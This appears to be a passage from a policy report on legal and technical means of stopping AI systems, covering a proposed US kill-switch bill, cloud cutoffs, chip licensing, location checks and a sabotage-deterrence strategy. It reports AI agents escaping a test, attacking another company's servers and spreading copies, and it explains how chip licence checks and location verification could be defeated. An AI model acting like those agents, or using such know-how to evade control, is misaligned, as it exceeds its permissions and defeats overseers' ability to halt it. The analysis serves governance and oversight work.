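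Under the bill, a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents broke out during a structured test, and OpenAI never sold the main model behind the break-in. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises both problems. On testing, the government could reasonably reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that Hugging Face's production servers were not part of one. But the bill leaves "other structured testing" undefined, and a company facing a fine would argue that everything the agents did was part of the test.

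The duty to be able to stop inference might cover the model even though it was unreleased. Once one product makes a company a covered entity, the duty applies to "a covered technology of such covered entity", which could include a model the company hasn't released. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part in the break-in.

The revenue test is a bigger problem. Read literally, it depends on what a company earned from the particular system in the previous year. GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 both came out in the summer of 2026, so they had no revenue in 2025. On that reading, the law would not cover a new model for at least its first calendar year, when its developer knows least about how it behaves in use. CISA could fix this when it revises the definitions.

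Even a law that clearly applied would have done little to speed up OpenAI's response, because OpenAI already had the technical means to stop its agents but noticed the problem late. The bill gives companies 15 days to report an incident, so a company that linked the break-in to its own agents on 20 July could have reported on 4 August, six days after OpenAI shut down the last copy it found. An order might still have helped the search for copies, because federal inspectors could have checked the company's reports that every workload was off.

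The June episode fits even less well. Amazon's researchers got Fable to do what they asked. The model did not resist a shutdown, hide anything or pursue a goal of its own, and nobody died. Homeland Security would have had no covered incident to base an order on. Commerce could still have sent the same letter under export law, which the bill does not change.

### The case for the bill and the case against it

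The sponsors argue, fairly, that nothing now obliges developers of the most powerful models to keep a working way to stop them. Perez finds that none of the published safety frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft treats the ability to interrupt a model as a design commitment. The bill's supporters add that customers will trust agents more if someone can reliably turn them off.

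Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues against such a law in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. He considers it "very unlikely" that the government could use one quickly enough to deal with a cyber intrusion, and the July timeline supports him. His description of the July agents as a system that did what someone directed it to do is less convincing, because nobody had directed them to attack Hugging Face.

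He also worries that a federal requirement would become a "false baseline of safety", with companies meeting the minimum and no longer competing to exceed it. Regulation sometimes has this effect, but this minimum would be higher than anything the companies have promised in public, so it could do little to lower their standards.

Thierer's remaining objections concern foreign competitors and abuse. He fears that the bill would put American developers at a disadvantage because American law does not govern Chinese systems. He is right that the bill's reach is limited, since it would not stop a copy of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 running in another country or any model whose weights are already public. Keeping the ability to switch off a hosted service probably costs a large company very little, so any disadvantage would come mainly from customers who fear that Washington might use the switch, and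 foreign customers learned in June that Washington can do that without this bill.

A mandatory off switch for an information service also raises free-speech concerns, and Thierer calls it "extraordinarily dangerous" if a government abuses it. A 2010 proposal for an internet kill switch failed partly for this reason. The June directive illustrates the danger, because the administration cut off a service with, by Anthropic's count, hundreds of millions of users and gave no technical reasons. The bill would at least define triggers and require a report to Congress after each order. But an administration could avoid those limits by using the export route instead, unless the bill also closed that route.

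On 26 November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted it passed in the lame-duck session, between the November election and the new Congress. If it does not pass by 3 January 2027, it lapses and someone must introduce it again. Its prospects could improve in the new Congress, because Democrats will have more power there and so will Lieu. Democrats won majorities in both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and Lieu will join the House leadership as chair of the Democratic caucus.

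### Stopping duties in other laws

Few governments have gone further. Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and company policies, and found that seven contained binding duties or powers to stop something.

| Law | Who can or must stop what |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Providers must build a stop function into high-risk systems; deployers must suspend use if they have reason to see a risk; regulators can order systems and models off the market |
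| California AI Transparency Act (2024) | A provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has disabled the labelling of AI-made content |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Providers must stop generating illegal content; regulators can suspend the service |
| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | Providers must limit or stop a service on finding a major security threat; regulators can order it stopped |
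| Korea, informatization act | The head of any central agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body |
| Korea, AI act (2026) | The science minister can order an operator to end a violation, after an investigation |
| Vietnam, AI law (2025) | Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident; agencies can require suspension or recall |

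Only the EU act, Korea's informatization act and Vietnam's law provide for stopping a system while it is running. The other laws mostly provide for suspending a service or ending a customer's right to use one.

The EU's rule is the most specific about engineering. Once its duties for high-risk systems apply, the person overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The provider must build this in and explain it in the instructions, and whoever uses the system must assign someone to oversee it. No public authority may press the button, but regulators have separate powers over what is on the market. For a general-purpose model, the European Commission can require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or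 €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall makes sense for a product with a persistent defect, but it is a slow way to deal with an agent that is attacking somebody's servers.

In Korea any agency head can demand a shutdown, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts that this would work in an emergency, because the law sets up no institution to handle one. Vietnam divides the responsibility most clearly, giving developers duties and agencies a parallel power.

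California's legislature passed a broader bill, S.B. 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The bill would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" covering training, the finished model and every derivative under their control. It would also have extended this requirement to operators of large computing clusters, putting a legal duty on suppliers of compute.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

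To find out what happens in practice, Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses involving AI. Its May 2026 edition held 1,480 incidents from 2003 onwards. He used 80 of them to develop his questions and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. He settled disagreements by rules he had fixed beforehand and decided the hard cases himself. After he removed incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, 1,213 remained.

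Nobody and nothing stopped the system in 972 of these, or about 80%. The other 241 break down as follows:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from an agency or the executive | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 |

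The 34 cases in which a platform or cloud provider stepped in come closest to cutting off a system's compute or data. They make up 14% of the stops and under 3% of all the incidents. Government orders were more common, at 58, though these include orders from aviation and road regulators using long-standing powers, as when the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019.

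Perez also asked whether the system could have been stopped in the 972 incidents where it was not. In 340, someone could have stopped it. In the other 632, a stop was conceivable, but the legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and the technology in 126. For agentic systems, in which he includes self-driving cars and robots, the technology was by contrast missing in 30 of 35 cases. A shutdown law such as Lieu's would therefore help least with the systems that most worry its sponsors, unless its duty to maintain a technical capability prompted companies to develop the missing technology.

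The 80% includes many harms that were over before anyone could react, because Perez counts a withdrawal after the harm is complete as no stop. It therefore doesn't measure how often attempts to stop an AI system fail. When a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry in 2016 and killed its driver, for example, there was no ongoing event to interrupt. The database also records only incidents the public hears about, so cases where a company quietly halted a misbehaving system before it did damage may be missing from it.

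The classification also has weak points. The two models agreed in about 80% of cases on what stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, because "no stop" is so often the right answer. Perez rechecked 24 deliberately difficult incidents on which both models agreed and changed the classification of five, so two models from rival companies can make the same mistake.

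His finding that law is usually what is missing depends heavily on how he classified deepfakes and similar content. He counted them as legal gaps because he judged that victims mainly lack a remedy that works across borders. Someone who thinks the main obstacle is that such content is hard to screen in advance would count many of them as technical gaps. His finding that there were few stops is more robust. It holds when he keeps only the incidents on which both models agreed, and settling the contested cases the other way raises the share without a stop to about 86%.

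### Cutting the electricity

Perez recommends an emergency public power to order a halt at the level of infrastructure, meaning the equipment and services on which AI systems run. A Texas law already lets a utility disconnect a data centre, though the law is unrelated to how an AI system behaves. Senate Bill 6, enacted in June 2025, covers electricity users large enough to strain the grid. The threshold is 75 megawatts at a single site, unless the Public Utility Commission of Texas sets a lower one.

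For large users that connect after 31 December 2025, the utility must have a way to cut their supply during "firm load shed". This is the last stage of a grid emergency, when demand exceeds the available power and the grid operator orders utilities to disconnect customers to keep the whole system from collapsing. An official who wanted to stop a dangerous model outside such an emergency would need some other authority.

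The Texas law also requires large users to disclose backup generators that can supply at least half of the site's demand and cannot feed power into the grid. In an emergency, once the grid operator has used nearly all its other options, it can have the utility tell these customers either to switch to their generators or to reduce their demand. The aim is to reduce demand on the grid, so a data centre may keep computing on its own generators.

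Most data centres are built to do exactly that. When the grid fails, batteries take over at once and carry the load for some minutes while diesel generators start. The site then runs for as long as the fuel lasts. A diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre for each kilowatt-hour, so a data centre drawing 100 megawatts, or 100,000 kilowatts, uses about

100,000 × 0.25 = 25,000 litres an hour,

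or 600,000 litres a day. A large road tanker carries something over 30,000 litres, so the site would need nearly 20 deliveries a day once its tanks ran dry. In the winter storm of February 2021, Texas utilities cut off customers for almost three days. A site with a day's fuel could have got through that only if the tankers kept coming, on icy roads and in competition with hospitals.

Cutting the grid connection therefore stops a data centre only after a delay, and the length of the delay depends on the site. The owner of a data centre used for training may decide not to pay for enough generators to power every accelerator, since a training run can resume from its last checkpoint when power returns. Such a site would shut down quickly. Other AI data centres generate their own power from natural gas, as xAI's in Memphis has done, and could keep running without the grid as long as they had gas.

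A model may run in more than one data centre. If a site in Texas were disconnected, the company could send customers' requests to its other sites, so the service might only become slower.

The utility controls only the grid connection. An authority would need the owner's cooperation or people inside the building to switch off the backup supply as well. Otherwise it would have to block fuel deliveries and wait for the fuel on site to run out.

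## Refusing computing power: cloud accounts and licensed chips

In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew some of the cloud storage and AI services that an intelligence unit of the Israeli military was using.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200 is roughly Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported, with +972 Magazine and Local Call, that the unit kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, where officers could play back and analyse them. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a reprint of the Guardian's follow-up, puts the collection at up to 8,000 terabytes, stored in a data centre in the Netherlands.

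Microsoft announced a review on 15 August and told its staff the outcome on 25 September. Brad Smith, the company's president, wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that it had disabled "specified" subscriptions belonging to one unit of Israel's defence ministry, including particular storage and AI services. Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel continued. Campaigners complained that most of its contract with the Israeli military remained in place, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft blocks Israeli military's access to some cloud services* (2025). In May 2026 EFF, a digital-rights group, was still objecting that Microsoft had not explained exactly which services it had suspended.

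The recordings had probably gone before the cutoff. Sources told the Guardian that the unit moved them out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of the first article, and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's questions. If the unit moved all 8,000 terabytes (6.4 × 10¹⁶ bits) in a week, it needed an average speed of

6.4 × 10¹⁶ ÷ 604,800 seconds ≈ 1.06 × 10¹¹ bits per second,

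or about 106 gigabits per second. That is a lot of bandwidth, but a large cloud customer can get it. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up one eight-thousandth of the space, so a customer who wanted to rescue a model would need far less warning.

Unnamed analysts in Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025), published on the day of the announcement, predicted that changing providers would take time and effort and might temporarily make the unit's analysis less efficient, but would be unlikely to paralyse its intelligence gathering. This seems reasonable for a customer that had its data and somewhere else to take it.

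Microsoft took seven weeks from the first article to announce the cutoff, partly because it would not look at what the customer had stored. Smith said that the reviewers used only Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and messages. They found evidence that the ministry was storing data in the Netherlands and using AI services, which supported parts of the Guardian's report. Smith also thanked the newspaper, whose sources knew things that Microsoft could not find out without breaking its promises of privacy.

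An operator that keeps such promises can see how much computing power a customer buys but may not know what the customer does with it. Microsoft could have suspended the account on 6 August and investigated afterwards, which might have prevented the recordings from being moved. But it would also have cut off a government customer based on a newspaper article, and other customers would have noticed.

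No court or agency ordered the withdrawal. A commentary in Lawfare treats it as evidence that private companies can also use "kill switches", in this case against a state's surveillance programme. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) reports that Microsoft later tightened its rules for work in conflict zones and that the head of its Israeli subsidiary left after an internal investigation.

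### Finding out who is renting

Microsoft knew who its customer was, but an operator that wants to refuse a customer with something to hide has to identify that customer first, as banks do under "know your customer" rules. The operator asks for a legal name, an address and the names of the owners, checks the answers against documents and lists of people it may not serve, and checks again when the ownership or the pattern of use changes.

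In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models that could help in cyberattacks. The proposal was based partly on an executive order on AI that President Trump revoked a year later, and Commerce does not appear to have finalized the rule.

In November 2026, Commerce's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), returned to the problem with a rule meant to stop foreign companies from avoiding chip restrictions by renting the same chips in a third country. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers have needed a licence since 19 November to send advanced chips to certain foreign data centres. The requirement applies if the supplier knows the data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing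 performance" to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another restricted country.

A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, for a score of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore

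12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

This agrees with TechCrunch's estimate of about 750 H100s or H200s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats that estimate.

The rule also covers chips that a foreign data centre has already installed. If the data centre starts renting more than the threshold to a restricted company, it needs authorisation, even though no chip has moved. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule could therefore take chips away from a company that is already using them.

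Foreign data centres have to check their customers because their suppliers must now ask about those customers. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's summary, a supplier that cannot get the information is presumed to know of a forbidden use. On paper, the rule also covers customers who get access through an intermediary. It also applies when someone else uses the chips to train or supply a model for a restricted company, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains.

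The threshold makes sense against a company training large models, but it does little to stop someone who only wants to run one. Kimi K2 runs on 16 H200s, so 750 of them could run 46 copies without requiring a licence.

### Several providers and false names

A customer can also split its rentals between operators. The threshold applies to one data centre or to a group of linked ones, meaning sites that function as a single whole by sharing resources, balancing work or replicating data. A company that rented 700 H100s from each of four unconnected operators would have 2,800 chips but would seem to stay under the limit at every site. If it connected the sites to train one model, Commerce could argue that they were linked. But it could run separate copies of a finished model without connecting them, and none of the four operators would know about the other three.

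False identities are harder to deal with. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* how smugglers usually get chips into China. A shell company or distributor imports them legally into a third country such as Malaysia, somebody relabels them and ships them on, and the shell company disappears. A shell company can also rent chips, which is probably safer because nothing has to cross a border.

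Someone who steals a cloud account doesn't need a shell company, because the account's real owner has already passed the identity check. The operator's best chance of catching the theft is to notice unusual use, such as a small online shop suddenly running 16 accelerators day and night.

A customer that one operator refuses can still try another. Operators could make refusals more effective by sharing the names of customers they have refused, but then a customer refused by mistake would be turned away by other operators too.

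The November rule applies to chips that leave the United States, so it also seems not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in an American data centre. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access when the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

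### Refusing to sell chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, with varying strictness. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that Commerce would refuse licences for certain chips with case-by-case review. Nvidia could then sell H200s to approved Chinese buyers, but Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the company said in November 2026 it had stopped. Neither the policy change nor Nvidia's decision affected chips already running in China.

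The owner of those chips falls behind gradually. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that the world's AI compute would grow tenfold in two years. On that forecast, a company that kept all its chips but could get no more would have a tenth of its former share after two years.

Smuggling and local production weaken even the slow effect. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China within three months. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). The author, a former congressman, blames excessive controls. He voted in 1998 to restrict exports of American satellites, and recalls that foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites with no American parts. The comparison is partly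 fair, but Beijing wanted its own chip industry anyway and would have supported Huawei without the controls.

Chipmaking machines are easier than chips to disable from a distance because they need regular maintenance. An earlier version of the Match Act, one of three export bills before Congress in 2026, would have banned companies such as the Dutch manufacturer ASML from servicing certain machines that Chinese factories already own. Eastland reports that the current text allows this servicing with American permission. If the US government refused permission, the factories would presumably lose output as their machines wore out or drifted out of adjustment.

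### How an operating licence works

Accelerators need no such visits, and a buyer can run them for years without further contact with the manufacturer. An operating licence would make the chip depend on a signed permission that expires. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed the idea in its 2024 report *Secure, Governable Chips*. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* summarises it as a chip that will not run without valid authorisation.

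The scheme relies on digital signatures. The holder of a private key, which is a secret number, can use it to sign a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. A licensing scheme could then work like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a private key in a protected part of each chip and records the matching public key. It also gives the chip the public key of the licensing authority.
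2. At start-up, or shortly before its current licence expires, the chip sends the authority a signed request with its identity and a new random number.
3. The authority looks up the chip and decides whether its owner may go on using it. If so, it signs a licence that names the chip, repeats the random number and sets an expiry date.
4. The chip checks the authority's signature and the random number, and carries on working. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence.
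5. If the licence expires before a new one arrives, the chip stops or slows down.

The chip needs a trustworthy way to measure time because an owner who controls the server can set the server's clock back. The designer could give the chip its own protected timer or have it count the hours it has been running. Counting hours is simpler, but the owner could switch off a licensed chip and save the remaining hours for later.

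The authority refuses a licence by not sending one. Disconnecting a server from the internet can block a remote shutdown command, but it doesn't stop a licence from expiring, and it prevents renewal. In the terms used earlier, the licence turns a stock into a flow, because the owner still has the chip but needs new licences to keep using it.

An expired licence could limit a chip's connections to other chips, a milder penalty than stopping it completely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes such a limit between groups of chips. In its example, 128 chips exchange data quickly with each other but have only a slow link to the outside. The link can carry text to and from users, but not the much larger volumes of numbers that chips exchange when many of them train a model together. This restriction would hinder a large training run but leave most customers'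 services working, including any harmful ones. A group of 128 chips can be enough to serve a large model at scale, since LMSYS used exactly that number for its large-scale deployment of Kimi K2.

### What a refusal would leave running

Suppose the world has 10 million AI chips, 20% of them lack the licensing mechanism, and licences last 30 days. An authority then stops renewing licences. If each chip normally renews on the last day of its licence and the renewal dates are evenly spread, about 267,000 chips stop every day. After ten days, about 2.7 million have stopped. After 30 days, all 8 million licensed chips have stopped and the other 2 million are still running.

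Those 2 million chips could run 125,000 copies of Kimi K2 at 16 chips each. How much the last 20% matters therefore depends on the government's goal. A government trying to prevent enormous training runs might accept leaving those chips unlicensed, especially if they are old and scattered, but one trying to stop a single escaped model would have to hope that the model could not reach any of them.

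Shorter licences let a refusal to renew take effect sooner, but they also make failures of the licensing service more dangerous. A sensible owner would have its chips renew before their licences expire, so that a brief outage did no harm. The time left on a licence when renewal is due is the longest outage that every chip can survive, and also the shortest time in which a refusal can stop any chip.

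| Licence length | Chip renews with | Longest outage that stops no chip | Refused chips stop after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 10 days left | 10 days | 10 to 30 days |
| 7 days | 2 days left | 2 days | 2 to 7 days |
| 1 day | 6 hours left | 6 hours | 6 to 24 hours |

With one-day licences, a fault lasting a full day would stop all 8 million chips, including those used by hospitals and banks. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause a suspicious run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A licence short enough to match that 30-minute limit would be very fragile.

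The authority could refuse a single owner with little harm to others, provided that its records showed who had each chip. But a cloud company's chips may run several customers' work on the same day. To stop one customer, the authority would still have to rely on the cloud operator or cut off the other customers using the same chips.

The unlicensed share would shrink only as new chips replaced old ones. If the world's compute grew tenfold and every new chip had the mechanism, today's chips would make up a tenth of the total, but they would all still work. Every manufacturer would also have to take part. CNAS accepts this and suggests that countries with access to the chips coordinate to build the mechanism into all the most advanced ones. Including Huawei would require American and Chinese officials to agree on who signs its licences.

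Training a model so that it runs only on particular hardware could help with the remainder. A thief who copied the model's weights could not easily use them on an unlicensed chip. Barnett and colleagues list this technique but rate its readiness as low.

### Keeping the key in the chip

Software companies and chip makers already sell products that check for a licence. Intel, for instance, has sold server processors with some functions locked until the customer pays to activate them. CNAS says that existing licence checks would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. A company that cheats on an Intel licence saves some money and risks a lawsuit, whereas a government that wants to keep a large data centre running can spend millions on defeating the check and work on the chips in its own laboratory.

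In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues gave a low readiness grade to mechanisms built into chips to restrict their use, and to checks that new chips really contain those mechanisms. They give this grade to ideas that lack a working prototype. Controls on a whole data centre, in which they include chip kill switches and limits on connections, got the highest grade, meaning they saw no technological obstacle. Physical access therefore looks like the quicker route for a government that can get it, because an inspector allowed into the building can already watch a technician switch off a rack.

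*Mechanisms to Verify* presents a somewhat more optimistic view of an add-on design, which places a secure processor beside the AI chip. The processor could control which other chips the AI chip communicates with, or save samples of its memory for inspection. A sealed enclosure would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. The paper estimates that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. If owners agreed, this would reduce the share of chips without a mechanism much faster than waiting for old chips to be replaced.

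The enclosure matters because a determined owner can attack the hardware directly. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they intercepted traffic between a server's processor and its memory and recovered secret keys from protected areas of Intel and AMD processors, including, in some cases, the keys a machine uses to prove its identity to outsiders. The attack does not transfer directly to accelerators, because an accelerator could keep its licence key inside the chip and never send it to memory. But it shows that an owner may need little money to defeat a protection that manufacturers designed mainly against software attacks.

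Someone who stole a chip's key could impersonate that chip. To run chips without permission, an owner would do better to steal the licensing authority's signing key and issue their own licences, or to disable the part of the chip that checks licences. If one of these methods worked on every chip of the same design, a whole generation of chips could run without licences at once, and the manufacturer might be unable to fix those held by a hostile owner.

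### Checking where a chip is

A licensing authority would often want to know where a chip is before renewing its license. The most popular method estimates the chip's location from the travel time of a message. According to Grunewald, a server in a known place sends a signal to the chip, and the chip replies with a signed proof of identity. Engineers have demonstrated this with Nvidia's H100.

The method works because no message can outrun light. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Half of the delay is the return journey, so a reply that arrives after t milliseconds must have come from within

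100 × t kilometres

of the server. Take a chip that is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets an answer in 3 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away and cannot be in China.

A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer. Passing messages through a computer in Malaysia doesn't help, because they still have to travel to Shenzhen and back. The real weakness, according to *Mechanisms to Verify*, is again the private key. If the smuggler extracts it, a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur can sign the replies while the chip works in Shenzhen.

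Ordinary networks also add delays, which make the location estimate less precise. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). This is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not Singapore from the Malaysian data centres across the strait.

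Nvidia has its own tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026, the company announced that neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out accelerators) outside the United States would have to use it (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Operators install the open-source program on their servers. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), it reads data from the chips and sends them to Nvidia's cloud, and on the two newest generations of chips it can also confirm cryptographically that the parts are genuine.

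Nvidia says that its Fleet Intelligence tool covers more than 100,000 chips. It has given no start date for the requirement, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for ignoring it. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery. Inspectors may find that chips are missing, but an accurate location report doesn't show who is renting them. Fleet Intelligence only reads data, so it cannot switch a chip off.

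### Nvidia's objection and China's questions

Nvidia has accepted tracking more readily than remote control. In an August 2025 company blog post, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's chips have no kill switches or back doors and should not have any. He argued that a built-in switch is a weakness that hackers and hostile governments would try hard to find. He cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in government access that the US government promoted in the 1990s and in which researchers later found flaws. He distinguished such a switch from a phone's remote-wipe function, which the owner controls and chooses to use.

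Five days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain, with documents, possible back doors in the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to satisfy American rules. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking features in exported chips, and claims by American AI experts that the technology for tracking and remote shutdown was already mature. The regulator published no evidence that the H20 contained either. Nvidia denied that there was a back door, and it had a commercial reason to oppose any American law that would require one in its next product.

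The CNAS report had already given one answer to Reber's objection, arguing that controls on chips need neither secret monitoring nor an insecure back door. The design of a licensing scheme can be public, so that outside experts can examine it and buyers know about it before they pay. Supporters of licensing can add that chips like Nvidia's already accept only firmware (built-in control software) signed by the manufacturer, so customers already trust the manufacturer to protect an important key.

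These replies answer the objection about secrecy better than the one about fragility. Under the scheme described above, a thief with the authority's key could issue new licences but could not cancel existing ones. To stop other people's chips, an attacker would have to disable or take over the licensing service and block renewals until the chips' current licences expired. Longer licences give defenders more time to restore the service.

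The authority could also divide the power to sign among three organisations and require any two of them to approve a licence. A chip would then lose its permission only if at least two organisations refused or failed to sign. This would protect customers from a failure at one organisation or an arbitrary refusal by one government, but it would also make an emergency refusal harder to arrange.

None of this would reassure a Chinese buyer who mainly fears that the authority will work as designed. The buyer would need a foreign government's consent every month to use chips it had paid for, and in June 2026 Anthropic's foreign users saw how quickly Washington can withdraw access to American technology. Such a buyer would have good reason to choose Huawei's chips even if they were slower. The scheme would then cover fewer of the chips that American officials worry about most.

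Fleet Intelligence only partly fits Reber's distinction. Customers install it themselves and can read its code, and it cannot disable anything. But foreign neoclouds must now use it.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been considering a much weaker measure than an operating licence. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to detect chip smuggling, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster sponsored the House version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that this text does not force manufacturers to add location tracking or remote shutdown. The text also lets the Commerce Secretary waive some requirements that would hurt American competitiveness.

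Under the committee's text, Commerce would have up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips going abroad. The term covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and periodic audits at the buyer's site would satisfy the requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that inspections must be random or at very short notice, because otherwise the owner can move the evidence before the inspectors arrive. She says she has no legal experience, but her point about inspections is sound. She also thinks the one-year deadline is far too long.

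The chip industry considered even this too demanding. According to Townhall, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Location checks have been demonstrated, and counting stock in warehouses is a long-established practice, so the description fits the more ambitious options better than the audits. It is also harder to defend now that Nvidia requires some of its customers to run a tracking tool.

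The bill became much more likely to pass in the autumn. By November, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it to the final package. Eastland's sources say he was the last lawmaker whose consent it needed. She expects the act to direct Commerce to require either location tracking or a way to monitor inventory.

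In early December 2026 the requirement was not yet law, because the defence bill containing it had not passed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. If this one passes with the one-year deadline intact, Commerce could wait until late 2027 to impose the requirement. Chips that buyers received before then would be exempt unless they moved again, and a chip found in the wrong country would keep working.

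## Sabotaging a rival's data centres

Refusing to sell chips to a rival state takes years to have much effect, and the rival keeps the chips it has. A government that wants faster results could damage the rival's data centres, or threaten to. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the major powers may soon restrain one another with this threat. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, a company that prepares training data.

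### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls its idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War stand-off in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being hit first. Under MAIM, a state doesn't try to get far ahead of its rivals in AI because it expects them to sabotage the project.

The fear is of superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important field. A state that built it first might be able to dominate everyone else if it kept control of it, but losing control would endanger everyone, including that state. Either way, its rivals have a reason to stop the project early.

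For sabotage to work, a state must be able to tell that a rival's project is becoming dangerous and disable it before the rival gains a decisive advantage. The rival must also believe the threat, and all this must happen without the threat or the attack setting off a war.

The authors describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

1. espionage, to find out what the rival is building
2. covert sabotage of the project
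3. open cyberattacks
4. physical attacks on data centres
5. wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* treats physical attack as a last resort and says it is not advocating it. It recommends that governments make the escalation ladder known in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a general war. They should also build large AI data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, and be able to disable a project by cyberattack so that they do not need missiles. Inspections would let a state show that a data centre was only serving customers.

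Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr soon criticised the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), a commentary for the research organisation RAND that describes the proposed attacks as preventive sabotage. This differs greatly from MAD, which threatens retaliation for an attack that has already begun. Under MAIM, a state would have to attack first because of something its rival might be able to do later.

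### Seeing what a rival is building

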